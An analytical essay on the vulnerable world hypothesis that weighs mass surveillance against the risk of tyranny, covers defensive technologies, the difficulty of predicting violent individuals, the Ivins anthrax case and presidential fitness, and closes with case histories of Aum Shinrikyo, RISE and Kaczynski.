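The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the guess. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or the like, as many people in technology were warning. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of weapons' lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build.

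The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Physicists' ability to kill people did not grow gradually during the 1930s, for example. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and knew explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the first chemist to work out how to light one might burn the whole surface. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without any warning in its records.

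Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He worries that extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases are a bad basis for changing the law. An unlikely disaster that more government would prevent has to be weighed against an unlikely disaster that it would cause, and nobody knows how to do that. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance because they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should also look for new dangers.

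### A libertarian's reluctant case for tyranny

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can nearly always turn it to bad ends. If that continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people someone will want to. Huemer calls this the first strong argument he has found against libertarianism. By "tyranny" he means an intrusive state and the end of privacy, but not concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government. The monitoring would apply "especially" to officials.

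Huemer considers two less drastic solutions and doubts both, because nobody can foresee every dangerous technology. He also thinks attack usually beats defence. In his account, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, America would build more missiles, which cost less than the means to stop them. That example involves two rich governments and does not easily apply to private individuals, since a lone attacker cannot outspend a country that has installed better defences.

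He also argues that humanity could produce 100 trillion future lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction carries an expected loss of 100 million lives. But if his solution, universal monitoring, added a one-in-a-million chance of a dictatorship that ruined all those lives, the expected loss would be just as large, which is the kind of stalemate Hanson had in mind.

Huemer ended his post by asking readers for a better alternative. According to *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, an online discussion of the post, he still called the argument "the strongest argument for a strong state" in 2021. One participant replied that his solution creates a single point of failure, run by people who answer to nobody.

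### Surveillance that protects liberty, and fewer people to watch

Nielsen is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's proposal but wants to know whether a better design is possible. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he thinks it has done surprisingly little harm. He asks whether engineers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plots and leave ordinary freedoms alone. Existing systems do poorly on outside oversight and competition, which encourages him because it leaves obvious things to improve. The comparison with Apple only weakly supports his idea, because Apple has competitors and has to obey courts. Its customers can also stop using its products, while nobody could opt out of the Panopticon.

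In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković would rather reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He points out that membership of this group, the apocalyptic residual, is not fixed, and that researchers should ask which experiences lead people to join it. He suggests life under totalitarianism. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance could lead more people to want to destroy civilisation.

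A novel is weak evidence that monitoring would provoke more attempts, and the increase would have to be very large to cancel out the benefit of an effective system. If monitoring stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the number of attempts would have to rise a hundredfold for as many to succeed as without it. But a system that stopped only half would have no net benefit if it doubled the number of attempts. Ćirković accepts that deradicalisation would not reduce the residual to zero, but hopes it would provide more time.

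He also wants a map of possible technologies, so that researchers can foresee the dangerous ones and avoid them. Amodei describes a similar case, a 2024 letter in which prominent scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which existing life might be unable to digest. According to the accompanying report, mirror bacteria might be one to a few decades away. A public map would also guide anyone looking for a weapon, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can raise the risk in this way.

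### Who would run the system?

The strongest objection to universal surveillance is that it gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Bostrom agrees that it could help despots survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He suggests designing the system so that it operates only if several independent parties consent, much like the two-person rule for a launch crew. He admits that people might still subvert it, or that others might copy a well-run system without the same protections.

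Amodei worries more about established powers using AI to seize control than about individuals using it to kill. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and AI would remove the risk that those people refuse. He thinks a powerful AI system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate, and fears that American law does not fully prevent it, because recording every conversation in public places would probably not be unconstitutional.

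Preventive policing therefore creates another position that a dangerous person might hold. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people often reach the highest positions of power. They define malevolent people as those with clearly elevated levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Malevolence differs from derangement, and threats may still deter a ruthless leader. But Waltz's argument for restraint assumed that rulers feared losing their countries, and a ruler who could detect every conspiracy at home would have much less to fear.

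Althaus and Baumann would like to screen candidates for very powerful posts, as governments already do for top-secret clearance, but it is hard to find a test that a clever liar cannot beat. Questionnaires are easy to fake, and former colleagues may have been charmed or bribed. Brain scans might one day show whether someone enjoys the sight of pain, but that would take much more research. The most dangerous people may never have been diagnosed, because they have enough self-control to stay out of prison and no reason to see a therapist. *Reimagining Malevolence* warns that present tests pick out the most conspicuous people, who are not necessarily the most harmful.

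Althaus and Baumann note that a government might also misuse a test by falsely labelling its opponents psychopaths. A government that already ran a Panopticon would have plenty of material to support the label. Their institutional remedies avoid this problem because they do not depend on diagnosing anybody. They favour democracy, the separation of powers, political stability and less polarised politics, which should make it harder for ruthless people to gain power. They also observe that choosing officials by lot would give malevolent people only the same chance of office as everyone else.

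They concede that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as great-power war is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and ideology or instability may explain much of what those leaders did. But the case for dividing power rests only on the possibility that a bad ruler will sometimes gain power, so it holds even if the psychology is wrong.

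### Many weak actors or one strong one

The choice is between leaving many weak actors free to misuse one dangerous tool and creating one strong actor with all of them. Suppose that without universal monitoring, individuals have a yearly chance *a* of causing a catastrophe, and that monitoring would prevent a share *e* of those catastrophes. Suppose also that each year the people in charge have a chance *t* of turning the system into a lasting tyranny, and that this would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe. Monitoring is worthwhile only if

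*ea* > *tk*.

If *a* is 1 per cent, *e* is 90 per cent and the two outcomes are equally bad, monitoring is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk of tyranny stays below 0.9 per cent. If *a* is only 0.01 per cent, the limit falls to 0.009 per cent, which no institution could credibly promise to meet.

There is more historical evidence about *t* than about *a*. Huemer remarks that, so far, only governments have been able to kill more than a few thousand people. They have killed tens of millions, with much poorer tools than the Panopticon. The high values of *a* all depend on technologies that do not exist yet or that few people can use. At present the strong actor looks like the greater danger, but that could change if someone developed a cheap weapon of the kind Bostrom imagines.

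The risk of misuse also grows with the number of governments running surveillance. If 190 governments each ran such a system, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of turning it against its own people, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17 per cent a year. A single world authority would leave only one possible tyrant, but nobody outside it to resist or take in refugees. Bostrom himself warns that a captured world government might permanently end political progress, because it would never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

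The world might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, Bostrom's minimum for devastation, but it might not recover from permanent total surveillance, because cameras used to find a plotter with a pathogen can also be used to find dissidents. Extinction would also be permanent, though, so the comparison depends heavily on how bad the worst private attack could be.

### Making attacks fail

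Better defences would reduce the harm from an attack without giving anyone the power that universal surveillance or world governance would. They also work whatever the attacker's state of mind. A deluded or suicidal person might still release a pathogen, but fewer people would die, and a group that wanted mass death might give up if it expected to fail. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, he would promote outbreak monitoring and better air filters, but be cautious about improving machines that make DNA.

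**Early detection** means finding a new disease before hospitals fill up, for instance by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and cases double every three days. There would be about 3,200 cases after 15 days and more than 100,000 after 30, so finding the outbreak on day 15 instead of day 30 would leave about 1/32 as many cases to contain.

**Vaccines** take longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Health agencies have since aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days. That alone would be too slow, because at the same rate of doubling the disease could reach everyone on Earth in about 80 days. If other measures slowed the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only about 3,200 cases when the vaccine arrived.

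**Clean air and protective equipment** could provide that delay. Buildings can filter their air or disinfect it with far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills microbes and seems to be much safer for people than ordinary ultraviolet. Essential workers could keep reusable respirators in storage. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air prevented half of those infections and masks half of the rest, each case would lead to 0.75 new ones and the outbreak would shrink. Clean air would prevent fewer infections if the disease spread mainly at close range or by touch.

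Amodei supports all of these measures but expects little from them soon. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require rapid coordination across millions of people. Unless the response is "lightning quick", he writes, much of the damage will happen first. New technology might shift the balance towards defence, but until then he would rely mainly on prevention.

His reply is convincing for vaccines and treatments, which have to catch up with the disease, but weaker against clean air, because a filter that is already running needs no warning or diagnosis. Filtering the air also answers part of Huemer's objection that nobody can foresee every threat, since it works on unidentified airborne diseases. The obstacle is the time and money needed to refit most of the world's buildings. None of this would stop a nuclear weapon, and Bostrom doubts that favouring defensive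 technology can solve the problem where destruction keeps a lasting advantage over defence.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader case for defence in a 2023 manifesto. He wants inventors to focus on tools that protect people without concentrating power, a position he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He argues that people have less need of a strong ruler to keep them safe when defence is easy. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of Huemer's, although both men start from a distrust of government.

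Nielsen sees considerable overlap between Buterin's programme and Bostrom's principle, and thinks neither explains how to make markets reward protection. For example, the owner who cleans a building's air pays the full cost, although many of the people this protects from infection never enter the building. Buterin has worked on new ways to finance such public goods, and Nielsen suggests a tax on dangerous technologies, similar to a carbon tax. Nielsen is also uneasy that answering every technological danger with more technology gives even more power to the people who build it.

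## Can dangerous people be recognised in advance?

Red-flag orders, staff vetting and medical panels for presidents all depend on telling dangerous people from harmless ones. This is close to impossible when screening a whole population, but much more feasible when someone has already reported a particular person.

### Mental illness and violence

The best-known American evidence comes from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed 1,136 patients after they left psychiatric hospitals between 1992 and 1995. Researchers asked them about violence every ten weeks for a year, and interviewed 519 people from the same neighbourhoods for comparison. According to *Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities*, patients without symptoms of substance abuse were no more violent than neighbours without such symptoms. California Healthline's *MENTAL HEALTH*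 reports that substance abuse raised the rate of violence up to fivefold among patients and tripled it among other people. Patients were also more likely to abuse alcohol or drugs. The violence in both groups was mostly against relatives and friends, and usually happened at home.

The study provides less evidence about psychosis than its fame suggests. In a published debate over the study, Torrey, Stanley and colleagues report that only 17 per cent of the patients had schizophrenia, while 40 per cent had depression. A later analysis, described in Psychiatric News (2015), looked at 100 of the patients who had been violent at least twice and found that psychosis immediately preceded only about 12 per cent of their violent incidents. More patients suffered violence from others over the year (43 per cent) than committed it (28 per cent), according to Psychiatric News (2017).

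Serious mental illness does seem to raise the risk somewhat. Jeffrey Swanson and his colleagues estimated from American household surveys that it accounts for about 4 per cent of violence, and Seena Fazel and Martin Grann put its share of violent crime in Sweden at about 5 per cent. If a fraction *f* of the population has an illness that makes people *r* times as likely to be violent, the share of violence due to the illness is

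*f*(*r* − 1) / [1 + *f*(*r* − 1)].

If 2 per cent of people are ill and they are three times as likely as others to be violent, curing all of them would prevent only about 3.8 per cent of violence, even if the illness caused all of the extra risk.

Psychosis is more common among mass killers than in the general population, where perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of people have a psychotic disorder at some time. Gary Brucato and his colleagues examined 1,315 mass murders and found signs of psychosis at some point in the lives of 11 per cent of the killers, and 8 per cent of those who used guns. Jillian Peterson and her colleagues studied 172 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States. They judged that psychosis played no part in 69 per cent of cases and a major part in about 10 per cent. Both teams relied heavily on public records, which can miss an illness or exaggerate one after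 the event.

The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) drew on police files. It confirmed an earlier psychiatric diagnosis for 16 of 63 attackers, three of whom had a psychotic disorder. It could not establish whether another 23 had been diagnosed, so the share with a diagnosis lies between 25 and 62 per cent. The study also cites an estimate that 46 per cent of American adults have a diagnosable mental illness at some time in their lives. A diagnosis therefore does very little to distinguish future attackers from other people.

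### What people noticed beforehand

Behaviour is a better guide than diagnosis. In all 63 of the FBI's cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour by the attacker, and attackers had shown between four and five such behaviours on average. More than half had told a third party that they meant to hurt someone, which investigators call "leakage". Among attackers whose planning time the FBI could establish, 77 per cent had planned for a week or more.

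People who noticed warning signs often did not report them. In 83 per cent of cases someone raised the matter with the attacker, but someone told the police in only 41 per cent. In 54 per cent, at least one person did nothing. Silver and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice were family and friends, who may hold back out of loyalty, disbelief or fear of the consequences.

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 American attacks between 2016 and 2020 in which at least three people were hurt or killed. About three-quarters of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways that worried others, compared with 100 per cent in the FBI's study. The FBI's figure is higher partly because, from an initial 160 shootings, the FBI kept only those with detailed background material in the police files. It also counted unease at any time before the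 attack.

Both studies, like the U.S. Secret Service's earlier study of school attacks, looked only at known attackers. Frequent arguments with a boss, for example, seem sinister only after a shooting. The Secret Service says that most people who show these behaviours will never attack anyone, and that attackers fit no single profile. The FBI team also knows of no checklist or algorithm that identifies attackers.

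### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent test would struggle, because attackers are so rare. Imagine a million people, ten of whom will carry out a mass attack, and a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for attackers and harmless people alike. It would flag

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 attackers and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless people.

Someone the test flags has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker. That is a hundred times the risk for a person picked at random, but still far too low to justify locking anyone up. For even half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only one harmless person in 100,000.

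Real tests are much less accurate than that. Fazel and his colleagues pooled studies of nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients, whom professionals had assessed with standard tools. The tools for predicting violence flagged 92 per cent of those who later became violent, but correctly cleared only 36 per cent of those who did not. In these high-risk groups, about two in five of the people flagged went on to be violent, which is useful to a parole board. Screening the million people with the same accuracy would flag about 640,000 of them, including nine attackers.

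Investigating someone whom others have already reported is much easier. Suppose that relatives, colleagues and teachers report 1,000 of the million, and that four of the ten attackers are among them, roughly the proportion that came to the attention of police in the FBI's study. The 99 per cent test would then flag about 14 people, four of them attackers. The test is as accurate as before, but the reports have already raised the proportion of attackers among those tested from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 250.

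An investigator can also keep collecting evidence, which may show that a threat was a joke or that the person has bought a weapon and visited the target. Early responses can be mild. Offering counselling does little harm to someone who was never going to attack, so a team can act on a much lower probability than a court would need to order detention. This is why the Secret Service says that threat assessment is not designed to predict who will become violent.

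The drawback is that the six attackers whom nobody reported would not be investigated. A report also doesn't guarantee that police will prevent an attack, since they had repeatedly visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home before the shooting. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people with guns or knives, so it may not apply to someone preparing a biological attack.

Companies that monitor chatbots face the base-rate problem on a huge scale. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, so a filter that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 would flag more than 8,000 people. The company knows only what the user has typed, so it is less able than a threat assessment team to distinguish someone writing a novel from someone planning an attack.

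### Checking people who already have access

Nuclear forces and laboratories have a smaller group to watch, and its members accept the checks as a condition of the job. Everyone in the US armed forces with nuclear weapons duties must belong to a reliability programme. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out its procedures. A certifying official, normally the commander, decides who is fit to join. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) reports that commanders continue to assess their staff after that, and that the standards apply both on and off duty.

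The official can suspend someone at once, for example while doctors assess apparently suicidal behaviour. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year (ClearanceJobs, 2025). Grounds for permanent removal include a severe substance use disorder, the loss of a security clearance, or simply the official's loss of confidence in the person. Nobody has to show that the person is dangerous. That standard is reasonable for access to nuclear weapons, where a person removed by mistake loses a post, but it would be unacceptable for detention, where they would lose their liberty.

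The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* applies similar continuous evaluation to people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials and facilities. It screens them for judgement impaired by illness, drugs or alcohol, and for anything else that might make them a security risk.

The FBI checks laboratory staff who work with dangerous pathogens by searching records, using a form and fingerprints that the laboratory sends in, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. It turns down fewer than 1 per cent of the people it checks. The search can find a conviction but not a breakdown that left no official record, so laboratories are also supposed to watch their own staff. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* recommends that colleagues look out for aggression, depression, high stress and suspicious behaviour.

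The nuclear programme removes far more people. In the mid-1980s it took about 5,000 people a year off nuclear weapons duties for drug, alcohol, psychological and other problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). That was roughly one in twenty of the little over 100,000 people it covered. Herbert Abrams, the physician who publicised the figures, worried that thousands more with similar problems must still be on duty. The Pentagon said it was satisfied with the programme.

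The number of removals cannot settle that disagreement. If one person in the force were planning sabotage, removing 5 per cent of the staff at random would have a 5 per cent chance of removing him. If his behaviour made him ten times as likely as his colleagues to be removed, that chance would be about 50 per cent. This would be a large improvement over random removal, but the programme would still miss him about half the time.

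Evidence from Sweden suggests that psychological tests at entry add little. Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell (2026), in *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally*, studied 650 people who had volunteered for military training and whom the armed forces later investigated as possible security risks. On a three-point scale of psychological functioning, these people had averaged 2.21 at selection, compared with 2.26 for a random control group. Age and sex were better predictors than any of the psychological ratings. In 361 cases the main problem began only after selection, on average about four years later, so no entrance test could have found it.

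Most of the Swedish cases involved drugs, violence or other ordinary crime, and none is known to have been a plot to kill many people. The armed forces had also reduced a nine-point scale to three points to protect people's identities, which may have hidden extreme scores. The results still support the American practice of continuing to check people after they start work. But *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* warns that heavy surveillance may erode trust and discourage staff from reporting their worries, and those reports make the base-rate problem manageable.

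### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins joined the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1980 and worked on anthrax vaccines there for the rest of his career. Friends knew him as a practical joker who played the organ in church and could juggle on a unicycle. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI asked Ivins, among others, to examine the powder.

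Few of Ivins's colleagues knew about the rest of his life. According to ProPublica, which investigated the case with PBS *Frontline* and McClatchy, he became obsessed with a student sorority after one of its members rejected him at university. He broke into two of its houses, stalked a former member, stole her laboratory notebook and vandalised her fiancé's car. Later he told a therapist that he had planned to poison a former technician and had given up the plan at the last minute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) quotes an e-mail from August 2000 in which he described having "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts".

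In 2011 a panel of experts, mostly psychiatrists, reported on what the army could have known about Ivins. CBS News' *Panel* recounts that he had left his psychiatric history off medical forms. But on disclosure forms he had named a psychiatrist he saw about a year before the army hired him. He had revealed a dangerous side to her, yet background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that he would have lost his security clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if his history had been known. Good Morning America quotes the panel's finding that the information was "readily available" to anyone who had pursued it.

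The FBI's first suspect was a different scientist, Steven Hatfill. He had once commissioned a study of a mailed anthrax attack, and around the time of the letters he was taking an antibiotic that treats anthrax. Many people told the FBI they suspected him. The U.S. Department of Justice later noted that his use of the drug was also consistent with an infection he had, and ruled him out because he had never had access to the batch of spores it thought was the source. The government paid him $5.8 million. His case shows that a false alarm can remain convincing through years of investigation by a well-funded agency.

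By 2007 the investigators had concluded that the spores came from a flask in Ivins's care. They also cited the many hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night before each mailing, his fear that his vaccine research would end, and the mailbox's location outside an office of the sorority. In July 2008 he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers, and a psychiatric hospital then held him against his will. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that, in the panel's view, this prevented a mass shooting. He killed himself later that month, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the evidence.

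Some of that evidence is weaker than the Justice Department said. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source but did not prove it. *Anthrax* (2014), a report by the US government's audit agency, the GAO, criticised the FBI's statistics and sampling. Neither body took a position on his guilt.

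Prosecutors had said Ivins gave them false samples to hide the match, but ProPublica found that he had made available at least three other samples containing the incriminating genetic variants. His former boss disputed the motive too, saying the vaccine research already had a full year's funding. Claire Fraser-Liggett, whose genetic work was central to the case, said she would have voted to acquit him, although she thought he should never have had access to a potential weapon. Rachel Lieber, the lead prosecutor, replied that critics were picking at single pieces of a "vast" mosaic, and that a jury would have convicted him. The FBI also stood by its conclusion.

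The panel was not well placed to settle whether Ivins was guilty. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel, and its members read the records after the government had publicly named Ivins as the killer. Its criticism of the vetting stands either way. Burglary, stalking and a plan to poison someone are good reasons to keep a person away from anthrax, and they are much stronger warnings than a diagnosis. But if Ivins was innocent, better vetting would have removed a deeply troubled man without stopping the real attacker. The panel did not try to draw up a profile of bioterrorists from his case, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believes such a profile exists.

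### Illness in presidents

The base-rate problem hardly applies to heads of state, because there are very few of them and journalists and rivals study each one for years. But it is difficult to decide whether a leader's illness makes the leader dangerous.

In 2006 Jonathan Davidson and two other psychiatrists at Duke University published a review of biographies of the 37 US presidents who held office up to 1974. They concluded that 18 of the presidents, or 49 per cent, had met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives. Depression was the most common, at 24 per cent. Ten had a disorder that was evident while they were in office, and the psychiatrists thought it had probably impaired the work of most of those ten.

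The presidents' lifetime rate of mental illness, 49 per cent, is close to the 46 per cent that the FBI team cites for American adults, so presidents may be no more prone to it than the general population. Like the Otago review of nuclear-armed leaders, the study also relies on biographies, which are rough evidence. Only the last five presidents in the study, from Truman to Nixon, commanded nuclear weapons. Nor does impaired work necessarily make a president dangerous, since a depressed president may neglect his duties without becoming any more likely to start a war. The study lists Abraham Lincoln among the presidents who had depression.

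### The Goldwater Rule

American psychiatrists have a particular reason to be cautious about assessing living politicians. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and some offered detailed diagnoses without having met him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule. The rule, which binds only the association's members, says it is unethical for a psychiatrist to give a professional opinion on a public figure without having examined the person and obtained proper authorisation. In 2017 the association said that this covers opinions on a public figure's behaviour as well as formal diagnoses.

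The dispute over the rule has revived under President Donald Trump. In April 2026 the psychiatrist Bandy Lee and others wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, calling Trump psychologically unstable and dangerous. Lee says in *Urgent Warning to Congressional Leaders* (2026) that they asked Congress to take back its authority over war, create a "circuit breaker" against the use of nuclear weapons, and begin consultations under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment about his fitness. A year earlier, Trump's physician had reported that Trump was fully fit for office and had scored 30 out of 30 on a cognitive test. That test screens for conditions such as dementia and does not measure judgement or self-control, so the score neither confirms nor refutes Lee's claims.

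Lee argues that psychiatrists have a duty to society as well as to their patients, and that a private association should not silence them when a public servant poses a danger. She has long maintained that judging dangerousness differs from making a diagnosis and does not require an interview. Her view has some merit, because threat assessment teams rely heavily on what a person has done and on what others report, and a clever patient can mislead an interviewer.

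Defenders of the rule can reply that teams of that kind also have private records and witnesses, while a psychiatrist watching television sees mostly a public performance. That performance can mislead, as Nixon's attempt to look unpredictable in 1969 shows. Political views can also bias a professional's judgement, as many people thought they had in 1964. The psychiatrists who replied to *Fact* were self-selected, and fewer than a tenth of those it asked called Goldwater unfit.

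An official examination would avoid much of this dispute, and Lee supports the Raskin bill for that reason. She would also require candidates to pass a fitness-for-duty examination before taking office, as people in many other life-or-death jobs must. No law requires even a medical check of the president, who gives the order to launch, although a launch officer can lose his post because a commander has doubts about him. One examination before the inauguration would not be enough, because a president can fall ill or start drinking in the third year of a term. Most of the problems in the Swedish study likewise began after selection. The examiners would also have to look at judgement and conduct, because a rule that excluded anyone with a psychiatric history might have disqualified about half of the presidents in Davidson's study, including Lincoln.

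## Do the wish to kill on a mass scale and the ability to do it meet?

Failing to identify a dangerous person matters much less if that person could never carry out a mass-casualty attack. Amodei argues that the skill and the motive for such an attack have so far mostly belonged to different people, and that AI could change this. Few historical cases test this idea, because very few people have had both the wish to kill thousands and much of the means to do it. The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo came closest to having both.

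### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1984. Ten years later it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, a fortune in property and businesses, and members with science degrees from leading universities. Asahara taught that a final war was near. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), he came to believe that Aum had to start this war and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ.

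Some accounts, including ASPI Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, date Aum Shinrikyo's turn to violence to its failure to win seats in parliament. That explanation is probably too simple, because members had already murdered a lawyer who represented the group's critics, along with his wife and baby son, in November 1989, three months before the election.

Aum's biological programme came first and failed. In 1990 the group released what it believed was a deadly toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament building, and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. ASPI Strategist reports that some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no people were hurt. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's programme the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group yet discovered.

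Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 members killed eight people by releasing sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were due to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The attack on the Tokyo subway followed on 20 March 1995.

Sources differ on how many people the Tokyo attack killed. The count was 12 in the criminal trials and is 13 in most later accounts, including Kallenborn and Ackerman's. It is 14 when it includes Sachiko Asakawa, who was left severely disabled by the sarin and died 25 years later, in March 2020.

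The subway attack was far smaller than Aum had planned. The group had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly, and Aum shut it down in January 1995 after a newspaper reported traces of the chemical near its compound. In March its leaders expected a police raid and had a small batch made in a hurry. Japanese courts found that the attack's immediate purpose was to disrupt that raid, so Aum carried out the best-known act of apocalyptic terrorism partly to save itself.

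### Why so much money and talent achieved so little

The fullest account of the failure is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the research, which NTI says drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Asahara's absolute authority let the group start weapons programmes quickly and fund them generously. It also distorted the work, because he chose people for their devotion and nobody could safely tell him that a project was failing. Leaders had already isolated or killed dissenting members.

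Secrecy made matters worse, because Asahara kept the weapons work within a small inner circle that made little use of other members' skills and could not ask outsiders for advice. The group's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had given up his graduate studies to join. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas appropriately trained people can do more of the chemical work from written instructions. Aum's members had degrees but little practical experience of growing bacteria.

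Aum Shinrikyo's leaders also pursued too many far-fetched goals at once, including nuclear weapons and a machine to cause earthquakes. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame unchecked fantastical thinking and capricious leaders who paid little attention to their own scientists.

If this diagnosis is right, the wish to kill on a mass scale and the failure to do it had the same cause. A group will follow its leader into a war against the world only if it has stopped questioning him, and the same deference leads to bad science. That would be a version of Amodei's negative correlation for groups instead of individuals. But the argument rests mainly on one case, and states whose leaders nobody dared to contradict have built nuclear weapons.

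Aum also shows why it is risky to rely on attackers' incompetence. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the group. Persistence matters because ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. Aum's attempts were not independent, since the same people kept making the same kinds of mistake, but the group did learn to kill with chemicals within about four years of opening its first weapons laboratory.

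The Japanese police had reasons to suspect Aum from 1989 but gave it that time by moving slowly, partly because it was a registered religion. Even so, Danzig and his colleagues found that the expectation of a raid repeatedly disrupted the weapons work. A group that was watched more closely would probably have achieved less than Aum did.

### RISE and Theodore Kaczynski

Two college students founded a group called RISE in Chicago in 1971. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe its aim as killing off humanity and repopulating the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. The founders had some scientific training and had begun to work with pathogens, but they never carried out an attack. Two of their recruits went to the authorities, and police arrested both founders in January 1972.

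The founders of RISE had an almost unqualified wish to kill on a mass scale, but only a little of the ability to do it. To get more help, they had to tell other people their plan, and that ended the plot.

Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is a clear counterexample to the idea that disturbed loners lack patience and self-discipline. He had a doctorate in mathematics and had taught at Berkeley, and he built bombs alone in a Montana cabin for many years. The FBI caught him only after his brother recognised his ideas and phrasing in a manifesto that newspapers had published. A court-appointed psychiatrist gave him a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia but judged him fit to stand trial.

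Kaczynski's aims are harder to determine. Kallenborn and Ackerman place him among those who would be content to destroy civilisation and return people to the Stone Age, without wanting everyone dead. In his private journals he gave personal revenge as a motive, and he sent most of his bombs to particular people or places he associated with technology. Joy may therefore have been wrong to assume that Kaczynski would have used a plague if he had been a biologist. A man with Kaczynski's patience and Asahara's goal would have been much more dangerous than either, but no such person is known. If investigators were right about Bruce Ivins, he had the necessary skill, but none of the motives they proposed required a large number of deaths.

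### Three ideologies and a missing capacity

Kallenborn and Ackerman, two specialists in terrorism, ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity or bring about a global collapse of civilisation. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to, whether through despair, delusion or a private belief system that makes sense only to the person who holds it. But they think a lone individual would find it much harder than a group to acquire the means, and that in most cases everyone in a group would have to share the motive.

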